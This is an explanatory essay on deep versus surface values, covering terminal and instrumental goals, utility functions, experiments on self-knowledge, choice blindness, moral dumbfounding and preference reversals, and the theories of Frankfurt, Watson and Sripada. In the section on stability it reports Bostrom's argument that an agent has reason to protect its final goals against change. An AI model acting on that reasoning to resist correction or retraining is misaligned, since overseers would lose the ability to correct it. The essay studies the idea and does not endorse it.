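# Deep and surface values, and whether an agent's final goals ever change

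## What is the difference between deep values and surface values?

A surface value is one that a person states in words, either as something they care about, such as honesty, family or freedom, or as a rule, such as "never lie." Many psychologists and philosophers suppose that a smaller set of deep values, which some writers call latent values, produces these statements and steers people's choices. Several groups have reason to care whether deep values exist and whether they change. Moral philosophers who think that a good life consists in getting what one wants have to decide which wants count. Psychologists hope to explain behavior, and survey researchers would like to replace many questions about taxes, immigration and religion with a few about basic values. People who study artificial agents want to predict what a system will pursue in situations where nobody has tested it.

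An ordinary case shows the difficulty. A man says honesty matters most to him. A friend then shows him the novel she has worked on for six years. It is bad, but he tells her it is good. Some weeks later, he says kindness had mattered more to him all along.

Perhaps his values changed, and honesty came first only until he saw her waiting for his answer. Or perhaps his values stayed the same and he had misdescribed them, out of vanity or because he had never had to choose. A third possibility is that no fact settled which of the two he valued more until the friend asked, and he added "all along" afterwards. What he says suggests that he misdescribed his values, but he would probably say the same thing in all three cases, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

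Preference logic distinguishes precisely between a value that someone misdescribes and a value that is not yet there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a person's preferences as incomplete when there are two options that she neither ranks one above the other nor ranks equal. Sometimes there is only one correct way to fill the gap, because she already has a full ranking but has not reflected enough to find it. Sometimes there are several ways to fill it, and nothing determines in advance which she will take. And sometimes she cannot fill it at all, as when someone tries to rank the death of one friend against the deaths of two acquaintances. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that ordinary decisions are often of the second kind. The process of deciding, he wrote, is "not one of discovering such precise weights but of assigning them". If that is true of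 the man with the novelist friend, he made kindness outweigh honesty by lying, rather than discovering that it already did.

Perhaps only his vocabulary changed. In an online discussion, *How do you gain knowledge of other people's terminal values*, one participant was certain that a personal disaster had revealed what they lived for. A reply offered four other explanations: the person's means had changed and looked like ends; the ends had changed, so the disaster showed nothing about the earlier ones; the ends were the same but had new weights; or the person wanted the same things as before and now talked about them differently. Schwartz's well-known classification of values gives the last explanation some support. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), his chapter for the European Social Survey, puts "honest" and "helpful" under one heading, benevolence, defined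 as concern for the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact. By that classification, the man moved between two words for a single value. But when it came to the novel, being honest and being helpful required opposite things of him, so a classification that merges them cannot explain why he lied.

He may also have reorganised his values. *Value systematization*, an essay on how values become coherent, describes an agent that starts treating its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A man who now sees honesty as a form of kindness, and dispensable when it hurts, has done something like this. The new description fits his past equally well whether he discovered that structure or built it.

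### Values, goals, preferences and utility

Schwartz, a psychologist, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Honesty is a value in this sense because it can bear on a tax return, a tennis match and a marriage, whereas an opinion about one tax is too narrow to qualify. He adds that people's ranking of their values guides their actions, since most actions serve some values and work against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity but work against pleasure and novelty. Saying "honesty matters to me" therefore conveys little unless the speaker also says which values honesty outranks.

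A goal is a state of affairs, even one as minor as catching the 8.15 train, that an agent tends to act to bring about. The agent need not be acting on it at the moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Janet craves a yellow mango but will not go shopping for one. She still wants it, because she would get one if it were more convenient. A preference is a comparison between options, as when Janet prefers mangoes to pears. If an observer infers this from what she buys, without asking her, economists call it a revealed preference.

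The difference between ends and means is easy to miss in ordinary speech, because English uses "want" for both. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a man who wants to save his sister from a deadly infection and wants to give her penicillin. If he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her, but he would still want her to live. Her survival is a final goal (also called a terminal goal or an end), something he wants for its own sake. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental goal, which he has only because he expects it to help achieve another goal.

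A goal can be both an end and a means. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. A third kind of goal is an instance of another goal, rather than an end or a means. When someone who wants to be civil holds back from shouting at a drunk under the window, the restraint is part of being civil, not a means to it. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of want a "realizer desire". So honesty could relate to kindness in at least three ways. It could be a means to being kind, one way of being kind, or a separate end that sometimes conflicts with kindness.

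Philosophers have often used "intrinsic value" and "value for its own sake" interchangeably. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss a reason to separate them. A thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties. It has final value, or value for its own sake, if it is valuable as an end, and this is the kind that matters for goals. A widow may treasure a ring for its own sake because of who gave it to her, which is not an internal property of the ring.

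A top-level goal is a final goal that all the agent's other goals serve. An agent can have final goals without having a top-level goal. A woman may want her daughter to be healthy and her country to be just, each for its own sake, with no goal above them. A person who wanted only pleasure, and everything else as a means to it, would have a top-level goal. It is easy to stop too early when looking for a top-level goal. *Terminal Value*, an entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek in an online reference work on AI, describes a student who wants good grades in order to get a job, and treats the job as the final goal. Most students want the job for the sake of something further. The entry allows that a value can be an end relative to some means and still serve a higher goal.

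A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky gives "sister lives" the number 1 and "sister dies" the number 0. Suppose that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action:

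EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility gives the penicillin. If the man came to believe that penicillin was poisonous, the probabilities and the choice would change, but the utilities would stay at 1 and 0. In this scheme, instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what leads to what, and the utility function defines the final goals.

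In modern decision theory, an agent's preferences come first, and theorists construct a utility function to represent them. They can do this for any agent whose preferences are orderly enough, whether or not anything inside the agent resembles the function. The function is therefore not itself a deep value, and the agent doesn't have to want a high number. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek describe such an agent's final goal as maximising its utility function, but Yudkowsky's account seems more careful. In his example, the brother wants his sister alive, and the number represents how much he wants it.

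### What "deep" can mean

Writers distinguish deep values from surface values in at least four ways, and a value can be deep by one distinction and surface-level by another.

The first contrast is between ends and means. A value is deep in this sense if the agent wants the thing for its own sake, and it need not be old, hidden or noble. The entry on desire gives the example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win and has no further reason for wanting this. His wish is a final goal, but he picked it up during his life, would tell anyone about it, and might lose it if he moved to another city.

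Survey researchers more often use "deep value" to mean a hidden cause of many answers and choices. Schwartz calls values "deeply rooted" motivations that underlie attitudes and opinions, and *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* traces people's positions on public policy to two "bedrock" values. A hidden cause need not be something a person wants for its own sake. For example, a wish for money might explain someone's votes, career and choice of friends, even if he wants money only for what it buys.

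Some philosophers doubt that wants are inner causes. On the functionalist view, a desire is an internal state that helps to produce behaviour. On the interpretationist view, to have a desire is to behave in ways that an observer can best make sense of by attributing that desire, even if nothing separate inside the person corresponds to it. Economists have a similar dispute about whether preferences cause choices or only summarise them. An interpretationist can agree that Ben wants his team to win for its own sake but deny that this want is a hidden part of Ben. So someone can reject deep values in the causal sense and still accept final goals.

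"Deep" can also mean that the person endorses the value as their own. A smoker may prefer cigarettes to abstinence but want not to have that preference. Her craving explains much of what she does, yet she doesn't endorse it. Harry Frankfurt made such wants about wants central to his account of what a person is. Endorsing a value doesn't make it a final goal either. The man with the drunk under his window may want to resist his urge to shout only because he fears a rock through the glass, in which case he endorses his restraint as a means.

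Finally, a value may count as deep because biology or a designer fixed it. Schwartz derives his ten basic values partly from humans' needs as organisms, and he notes that inborn needs limit the values a society can pass on, so parents and teachers must tolerate some taste for pleasure and excitement. A monk can have that taste, as fixed as anyone's, and spend his life disowning it. Natural selection shaped human wants in ways that spread genes, but spreading genes is not people's deepest goal, because, as JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek point out, people do not have genetic fitness as a goal. They want friendship, status, love and health, which once served genetic fitness, and they want many of these for their own sake.

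People easily confuse final goals with fixed ones. The short forum post *whence unchangeable values* gives the example of being unable to decide to desire misery, and asks whether values that never change are "even more terminal" than the rest. On the definitions above, the question has no good answer, because whether a value is final does not depend on how long it lasts. Someone can want something for its own sake for only an afternoon, or save money all their life but always as a means to something else.

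The man who lied about the novel endorsed honesty, and may have still endorsed it while he praised the book. Perhaps kindness moved him to lie, or perhaps dread of an awkward evening. He may want both honesty and kindness for their own sake, and a readiness to be moved by a friend's distress may be partly inborn. Which value was his deep one depends on what "deep" means, so if the sense isn't specified, the question can have several true answers that appear to conflict.

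### Existence, stability and protection

People often treat three separate claims about deep values as one. The first is that deep values exist, meaning that something beneath what an agent says fits at least one of the senses above. The second is that they are stable, so an agent's words and tactics may change while its deep values do not. The third is that a rational agent would protect its deep values, and in particular its final goals, against change. Philosophers of AI call this protection goal preservation, or goal-content integrity.

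Deep values could exist without being stable. Ben's attachment to his hockey team is real, though he did not always have it. Similarly, the hidden cause of someone's answers at twenty could be replaced by a different one by fifty and still have been a real cause of the earlier answers. Deep values must be stable only if "deep" is defined as "fixed", and then the claim that they never change is empty, because anyone can defend it by relabelling whatever changes as surface.

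The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, pushed the defence of stability a long way by proposing to explain behaviour without ever assuming that tastes change. One of their examples is a listener who likes good music more the more of it she hears. They explain this apparent change in taste with a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is the appreciation she gets from music and Z is everything else she consumes. Appreciation depends on the time she spends listening and on a stock of skill, which past listening builds up. As her skill grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation. Because a given amount of appreciation now takes less time, she consumes more of it, while U stays the same.

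This account is coherent, and it shows that a change in what people choose does not prove a change in what they want underneath, though it does not rule one out either. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. That may be good enough for economists, but the method cannot tell us whether a particular person's final goals have changed, because it assumes they have not.

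An agent can have a stable value without trying to protect it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, aims to win. Nothing in its operation revises that aim, but the program does nothing to defend it. People also have lasting wants that they would be glad to lose. A man who has craved sugar for forty years might happily take a pill that ended the craving.

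The claim about protection needs separate premises about agents that foresee changes in their goals and can act on what they foresee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplies them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals later if it keeps them, and so has a reason to prevent their alteration. An agent can have this reason and still not act on it, or try to and fail. The claim could hold for some possible machine even if no human being had a deep value in any sense. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

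## Do the values people state explain what they do?

When people explain an act by naming a value, they are right only if the value helped cause the act. In daily life nobody can check this. A man who praises his friend's bad novel may say he did it out of kindness, but no one can observe what he would have done if he had cared less about kindness. Psychologists address this problem by introducing a cause themselves. They change one feature of a situation for some people but not others, see whether behaviour differs, and then ask everyone why they acted as they did.

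### Wrong reports of one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments of this kind and added several new ones. In the best known, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

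In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. People also made the opposite mistake. When 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, some versions included a description of the baby's filthy crib and others left it out. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

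Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses much as they would explain a stranger's, by asking what would plausibly cause such a response. These explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

An older experiment in their review, by Bem and McConnell, is relevant to the man's claim that kindness had mattered more to him "all along". Students wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. Students who had not gone through this procedure remembered their earlier views accurately. So people's attitudes can change without their noticing, and the man could be sincere in saying "all along" but wrong.

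Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results may not generalize. They add, however, that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that a cue may have been only one of several causes. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without a cue, about half of those who said it after the cue would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may be the right explanation for them. In the stockings study, a shopper who wants good quality and sees four identical pairs has to pick one somehow, and position may only break the tie. Her choice is weak evidence of whether she cares about quality when the pairs differ.

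*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case. It says that the stockings' position was a cause of the shoppers' deciding, and that introspection gives access to the deciding but not to its causes. It also objects that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning or remembering afterwards. This may defend introspection, but it gives less support to the idea that stated values explain actions. A man who says "I lied out of kindness" is making a claim about a cause, and if introspection doesn't reveal causes, he needs other evidence for it.

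Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found people much better informed about themselves. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and had them make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option came with scores on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. On the standard model, a person judges a home by adding up its scores, each multiplied by a weight for how much that attribute matters to them:

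value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's score on one attribute, and each w is the chooser's weight for it. Only 40% of participants chose this way. Most of the others used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, and the researchers' statistical models allowed for these. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices and compared them with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation stayed high when they left out people who had used only one attribute.

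Morris and colleagues tested whether the participants had simply drawn conclusions from watching themselves choose, as an outsider could. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did clearly worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Specialists had not expected the study's result, as 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. Participants were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% described their whole method correctly.

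The two sets of findings are compatible, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that people had no reason to suspect, while Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that people were trying to weigh. People apparently have a fairly good idea of what they are weighing but a poor idea of what else is affecting them. The man with the novelist friend may therefore be right that he weighed her feelings against the truth, yet not notice that dread of an awkward evening also influenced him. Unlike someone choosing a flat, he also has a motive to misreport his reasons.

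### Defending answers one did not give

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall went further and altered the choice itself. In their first experiment on what they call choice blindness, participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces, said which face was more attractive, and explained their choice while holding the chosen photograph. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later article on the effect, reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened and had still not detected 70% by the end. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

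Taste in faces may be too trivial to reveal anyone's values, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran the same kind of experiment with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement said that governments should forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. The statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper that came off when the participant turned the page, revealing a version with some of the statements reversed. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

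The experimenter asked each participant to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and to explain them. Before each explanation, the experimenter restated the answer ("so you do agree that…") to prevent misunderstanding. Participants caught about a third of the reversed principles and about half of the reversed issues on the spot. Even if everyone who said afterwards that something had felt wrong is counted as having noticed, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Some of these opinions were strong, since the undetected reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

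People then gave explanations that fitted the altered answer. Three raters who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the changes. But the more strongly someone had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice its reversal. Politically active participants noticed reversed issues more often than reversed principles.

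Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that opinions people fail to defend were never real, because that would mean about half of Swedes had no views on the most prominent moral questions of the day. Another explanation is that the surveillance question involves a trade-off between privacy and safety, and most people value both. A rating records which one they favored, but someone who cares about both can argue fluently for either side, especially when shown what looks like their own written answer. On this reading, the experiment shows that people can easily misremember how they balance two values, and perhaps never had a firm balance, but not that they lack the values.

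People may also retain some of their original answer. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found that people reported less confidence in political answers that had been reversed than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the reversal. If the original answer had left no trace, they should have been equally confident in both.

Explaining a choice can also change what people prefer, though. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people often come to prefer an option they had rejected, seconds after being presented with it as their choice. In Strandberg and colleagues' 2018 study of political attitudes, the shift was still present a week later, and it was larger among people who had argued for the altered answer than among those who had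 only confirmed it. Asking people to explain their values can therefore change their later answers, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find deep values by questioning.

### Moral judgments without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt studied people who firmly hold moral judgments they cannot justify. In his best-known story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, sleep together once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), an interviewer challenged whatever reasons people gave for condemning them, for example by pointing to the contraception when someone mentioned birth defects. Many eventually said that they could not explain it but just knew it was wrong. The share of the 31 students who thought the act was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32% after the arguments.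 Haidt proposed that a flash of revulsion produces the judgment and people look for reasons afterwards. If so, the principles people cite did not cause their judgments.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons but that the interview had kept them from using them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that sex would not harm the siblings' relationship scored about 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20. They then repeated the challenging interview with 28 students. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their mind on hearing the counterargument, and most eventually endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the act would have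 no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they had felt pressed to answer as they did, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students whose own beliefs gave them no reason to condemn the siblings. These students believed that the story was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Fourteen of 53 students met both conditions. Four of these had condemned the siblings, and after follow-up interviews only one still condemned them without being able to reconcile this with his other answers. By that count, the rate of dumbfounding is about 2%.

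The strict count has a weakness too, because it treats a student as having a reason if he endorses one on a questionnaire. People readily endorse reasons that played no part in what they did, as the readers of Updike showed. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, raises this objection. It counted a reason as the basis of a judgment only if people stated it in their own words as well as endorsing it, and in further studies they also had to apply it consistently to other cases. Few people met these requirements, and dumbfounding reappeared. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), an earlier article by the same group, notes that the original report had never been peer reviewed or directly replicated. Its third study put the rate of dumbfounding at 16% to 20%, or 24% to 32% if bare assertions such as "it's just wrong" also count. The effect is therefore probably real,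 but much less common than the 68% who went on condemning the siblings would suggest.

Dumbfounding need not be evidence against deep values, because any chain of reasons has to end somewhere. Ben, the hockey fan, would be dumbfounded too if an interviewer kept asking why he wants his team to win. A student who says "brothers and sisters should not, full stop" could be stating something she cares about for its own sake. But some people who talk this way give further reasons when asked. When Royzman and colleagues asked students who called norm-breaking inherently wrong why they thought so, about 71% appealed to bad consequences for people in general.

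### Preferences that depend on the question

Poor self-knowledge is compatible with having a definite preference that one describes badly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two psychologists, found something that is harder to explain in this way. In 1971 they reported experiments in which people chose between two bets and, separately, put a price on each. The bets came in pairs like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
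- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the two are worth almost exactly the same:

Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Many people who choose a safe bet over a long shot then put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $5, and would trade at those prices. A trader sells her the long shot for $5, lets her exchange it for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet back for $3.80. She agreed to every trade, but she now has no bet and $1.20 less than she started with. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

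The usual explanation is that people attend to different things in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the $16 and adjusts down too little, while someone choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning. If that is right, the form of the question partly determines which features people consider, so neither answer simply reflects a preference they already had.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, as it applied to economics, by adding real money and controlling for other explanations, but the reversals persisted. Plott later defended stable preferences with his discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need incentives, practice and feedback to discover them, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are a poor guide. A 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu supports him. Chu and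 Chu traded against people's inconsistent answers, much as the trader does above, and after losing money for a few rounds people mostly stopped reversing.

But consistency after practice does not show that people had the preference before they practised. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2003 that people's bids in repeated experimental auctions drifted towards the prices from earlier rounds. They may have been learning from the market what to want, in which case practice shaped their preferences instead of revealing them. The woman who has lost $1.20 has good reason to make her prices and choices consistent, and could do so by changing either one.

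Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an arbitrary number could change what people would pay for a product. In a 2003 paper, they had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and students in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet nearly everyone priced the better of two wines above the other, and the keyboard above a simpler computer accessory. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because an arbitrary number can set the general level of someone's prices while the differences between the prices remain sensible.

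Later tests have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had little influence on the prices people put on ordinary goods. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate effect on average. So arbitrary numbers probably affect the prices people name, though seldom threefold.

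Even in the original result, the students' ranking of the goods stayed the same. A student may have no idea what a bottle of wine is worth in dollars and still be sure which bottle she would rather drink. People who say how much they value honesty "on a scale from 1 to 9" may likewise give a number that means little, while their ranking of honesty against other values means more. But the students' ranking doesn't prove that they had a stored preference, since they could see both bottles and may have compared them on the spot.

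### Is there anything underneath?

Nick Chater, a British behavioural scientist, draws the most radical conclusion from findings like these. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that there is no hidden store of beliefs, motives and values for people to find by introspection. He compares this to vision. People feel that they see a whole page in sharp detail, but the eye takes in only a small patch at a time. In some reading experiments, a computer tracks the reader's gaze and replaces all the letters outside a small window with x's, and readers notice nothing wrong. The whole page seems to be there because they find text wherever they look.

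Chater thinks that when people ask themselves what they care about, the brain makes up an answer so quickly that they suppose it was already there. People's answers conflict with one another and depend on how the question is worded, and people may not object when an experimenter uses a strip of paper to reverse their written answers. If Chater is right, asking what someone really wanted is like asking what Anna Karenina was really thinking beyond what Tolstoy wrote.

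Unlike Anna Karenina, whose actions end with the novel, real people keep acting, and their actions have causes. Chater has to explain why they stay recognisably themselves. He says people improvise from memories of what they thought and did before, much as a judge decides a new case from precedents. That seems right, but it concedes much of what he denies. If a lifetime of such precedents reliably leads one man to spare people's feelings and another to tell them the truth, then each man has a lasting inner state that produces many of his words and choices. By the causal definition, that state is a deep value, even if it isn't stored in his head as a sentence. Chater's argument counts against ready-made answers, but much less against lasting dispositions to give certain kinds of answer.

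Improvisation also seems to have limits. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues that many researchers were wrong to expect people's judgments to shift with all sorts of small influences, such as the decor of the room, although changes in wording do affect those judgments. People's answers to some survey questions also stay much the same for years, which would be hard to explain if people made up their values afresh each time.

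The experiments do weaken the evidence that stated values provide. Suppose that half of all people rank honesty above kindness at the deep level, however that is defined, and that 90% of them say they do, but so do 75% of everyone else. When someone says so, the probability that it is true then rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%. If the two groups were equally likely to say it, the probability would stay at 50% rather than fall.

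Showing that people have no deep values would require evidence that their choices, and not only their accounts of them, lack any stable pattern that such values could explain. Preference reversals come closest, because they are conflicts between two choices people make for money. They are good evidence that many people had no settled ranking of two unfamiliar bets before someone asked, but a pair of bets is poor evidence about whether the same is true of honesty, or of a father's wish for his child to do well.

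## Which values do people count as their real ones?

Someone who has acted on a craving for forty years may still insist that it isn't part of who they really are. People make the same distinction about others. They say a man was "not himself" when he shouted at his children, but seldom say so of his apology the next morning. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes one desire more a person's own than another, and psychologists have tested how ordinary people judge this.

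### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*). He defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not do something. A person can have many of these at once, including conflicting ones, and Frankfurt uses "will" for the one that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes.

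Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. If he also wanted that desire to lead him to act, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He calls the rest wantons, including animals and very young children. A wanton may be clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

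Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win, though it never does. Frankfurt argues that by siding with this desire, the addict makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the other, so he can sensibly say that a force other than his own drives him to the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug even if he hated the craving, but it is his own. The wanton addict also takes the drug, but he has no view about whether he should want it.

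On this account, a person's real values need not be good. Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without any thought of morality. An action also does not show which desire the person sided with. The man who praised his friend's bad novel may have wanted to put kindness first, or he may have wanted to be honest and found that he couldn't.

The theory still faces an objection that Watson (1975) raised in *Free Agency*. The unwilling addict's wish to be moved by his desire to abstain is itself a desire. If it is more his own than the craving because a third desire approves of it, then the third desire needs a fourth, and so on without end. If it needs no such approval, it's hard to see why the craving did. Watson says that adding second-order desires to a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person could even be a wanton about them, and not care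 which prevailed.

Frankfurt acknowledged in 1971 that nothing stops people from forming desires of ever higher orders except "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue". But he added that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary, since calling the commitment decisive seemed to mean only that the person refuses to continue to higher orders.

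In later essays Frankfurt gave a better answer, which he called wholeheartedness. He compared a person who has made up their mind with someone who adds up a column of figures, checks the sum and stops. They could keep checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if they have good reason to think another check would give the same result. He later described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's desires, meaning that one has no interest in changing them. This satisfaction is not a further desire, so no higher desire has to approve of it.

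That ends the regress, but people can lack any interest in changing for bad reasons, such as exhaustion. Frankfurt therefore requires the satisfaction to come from an appreciation of one's own state of mind, which excludes someone who is too tired to care. It doesn't so clearly exclude the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth to like their lives. Watson's introduction to *Free Will* uses them against Frankfurt's original theory, because they could have the desires they want to have. They could also know this about themselves and be content with it. Whether their values are their own depends on whether the origin of a value matters, and a theory about how someone's desires fit together at one moment cannot settle that.

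### Judging good and caring

Watson's alternative distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, even though he sees no good in it at all. Watson explains this by separating two systems in a person. The motivational system is whatever moves them to act. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with their beliefs about the facts, leads them to judge what is best to do, all things considered. A person's values are the principles and ends they would say make for a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves.

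Watson explains which desires are a person's own without appealing to a hierarchy of desires. He says that people deciding what to do mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. An addict who judges that he ought to stop will, for the same reasons, want to act on his desire to stop. This second-order volition comes from his judgment, which also makes the desire to stop his own. Watson adds that nobody can step back from all their values at once, since rejecting some means relying on others.

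Watson's account ties people's real values closely to what they sincerely say they value, which is awkward because self-reports can be unreliable. He partly guards against this by saying that if someone never felt the least inclination to act on a supposed value, that would count against its being theirs. But a person can be calm, sincere and moved by a judgment, and still be mistaken about what matters to them.

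*Self-expression* (Sripada 2015) supports this point with the example of a man who had a strict religious upbringing. He judges that physical pleasure is sinful, and would do so even when cool-headed. But in Sripada's account, he cares about pleasing his family and his church, not about sexual propriety, and he takes his strict reactions as evidence of a conviction he lacks. A defender of Watson could reply that the man is deceiving himself. But we can't tell which of his judgments are self-deceived unless we already know which ones represent him.

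Sripada proposes that a person's deep self consists of what they care about. He gives the example of Katya, who wants to catch a bus to get to a class, to pass organic chemistry, to become a doctor, to help people in need. The chain ends there because she cares about helping them. To care about something, in his sense, is to have four kinds of disposition towards it:

- She wants it for its own sake, and not only as a means.
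- She wants to go on caring about it.
- She tends to judge that it is good and that there are reasons to pursue it.
- Her feelings follow its fortunes, so that she is anxious when it is under threat and glad when it does well.

Sripada brings out the second disposition by imagining a pill that would erase the attitude. Someone who cares about a thing might still take the pill, for good reasons, but part of them would feel the loss, whereas someone who merely wants it might not mind losing the attitude. So the man who would happily take a pill to end his craving for sugar doesn't care about sugar, however long he has craved it. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman's *The True Self* describes an experiment by Riis and colleagues that found something similar in people's attitudes to real kinds of medicine. People were willing to take drugs to improve their memory or concentration, but reluctant to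 take drugs to improve traits such as kindness and empathy, which they regarded as central to who they were.

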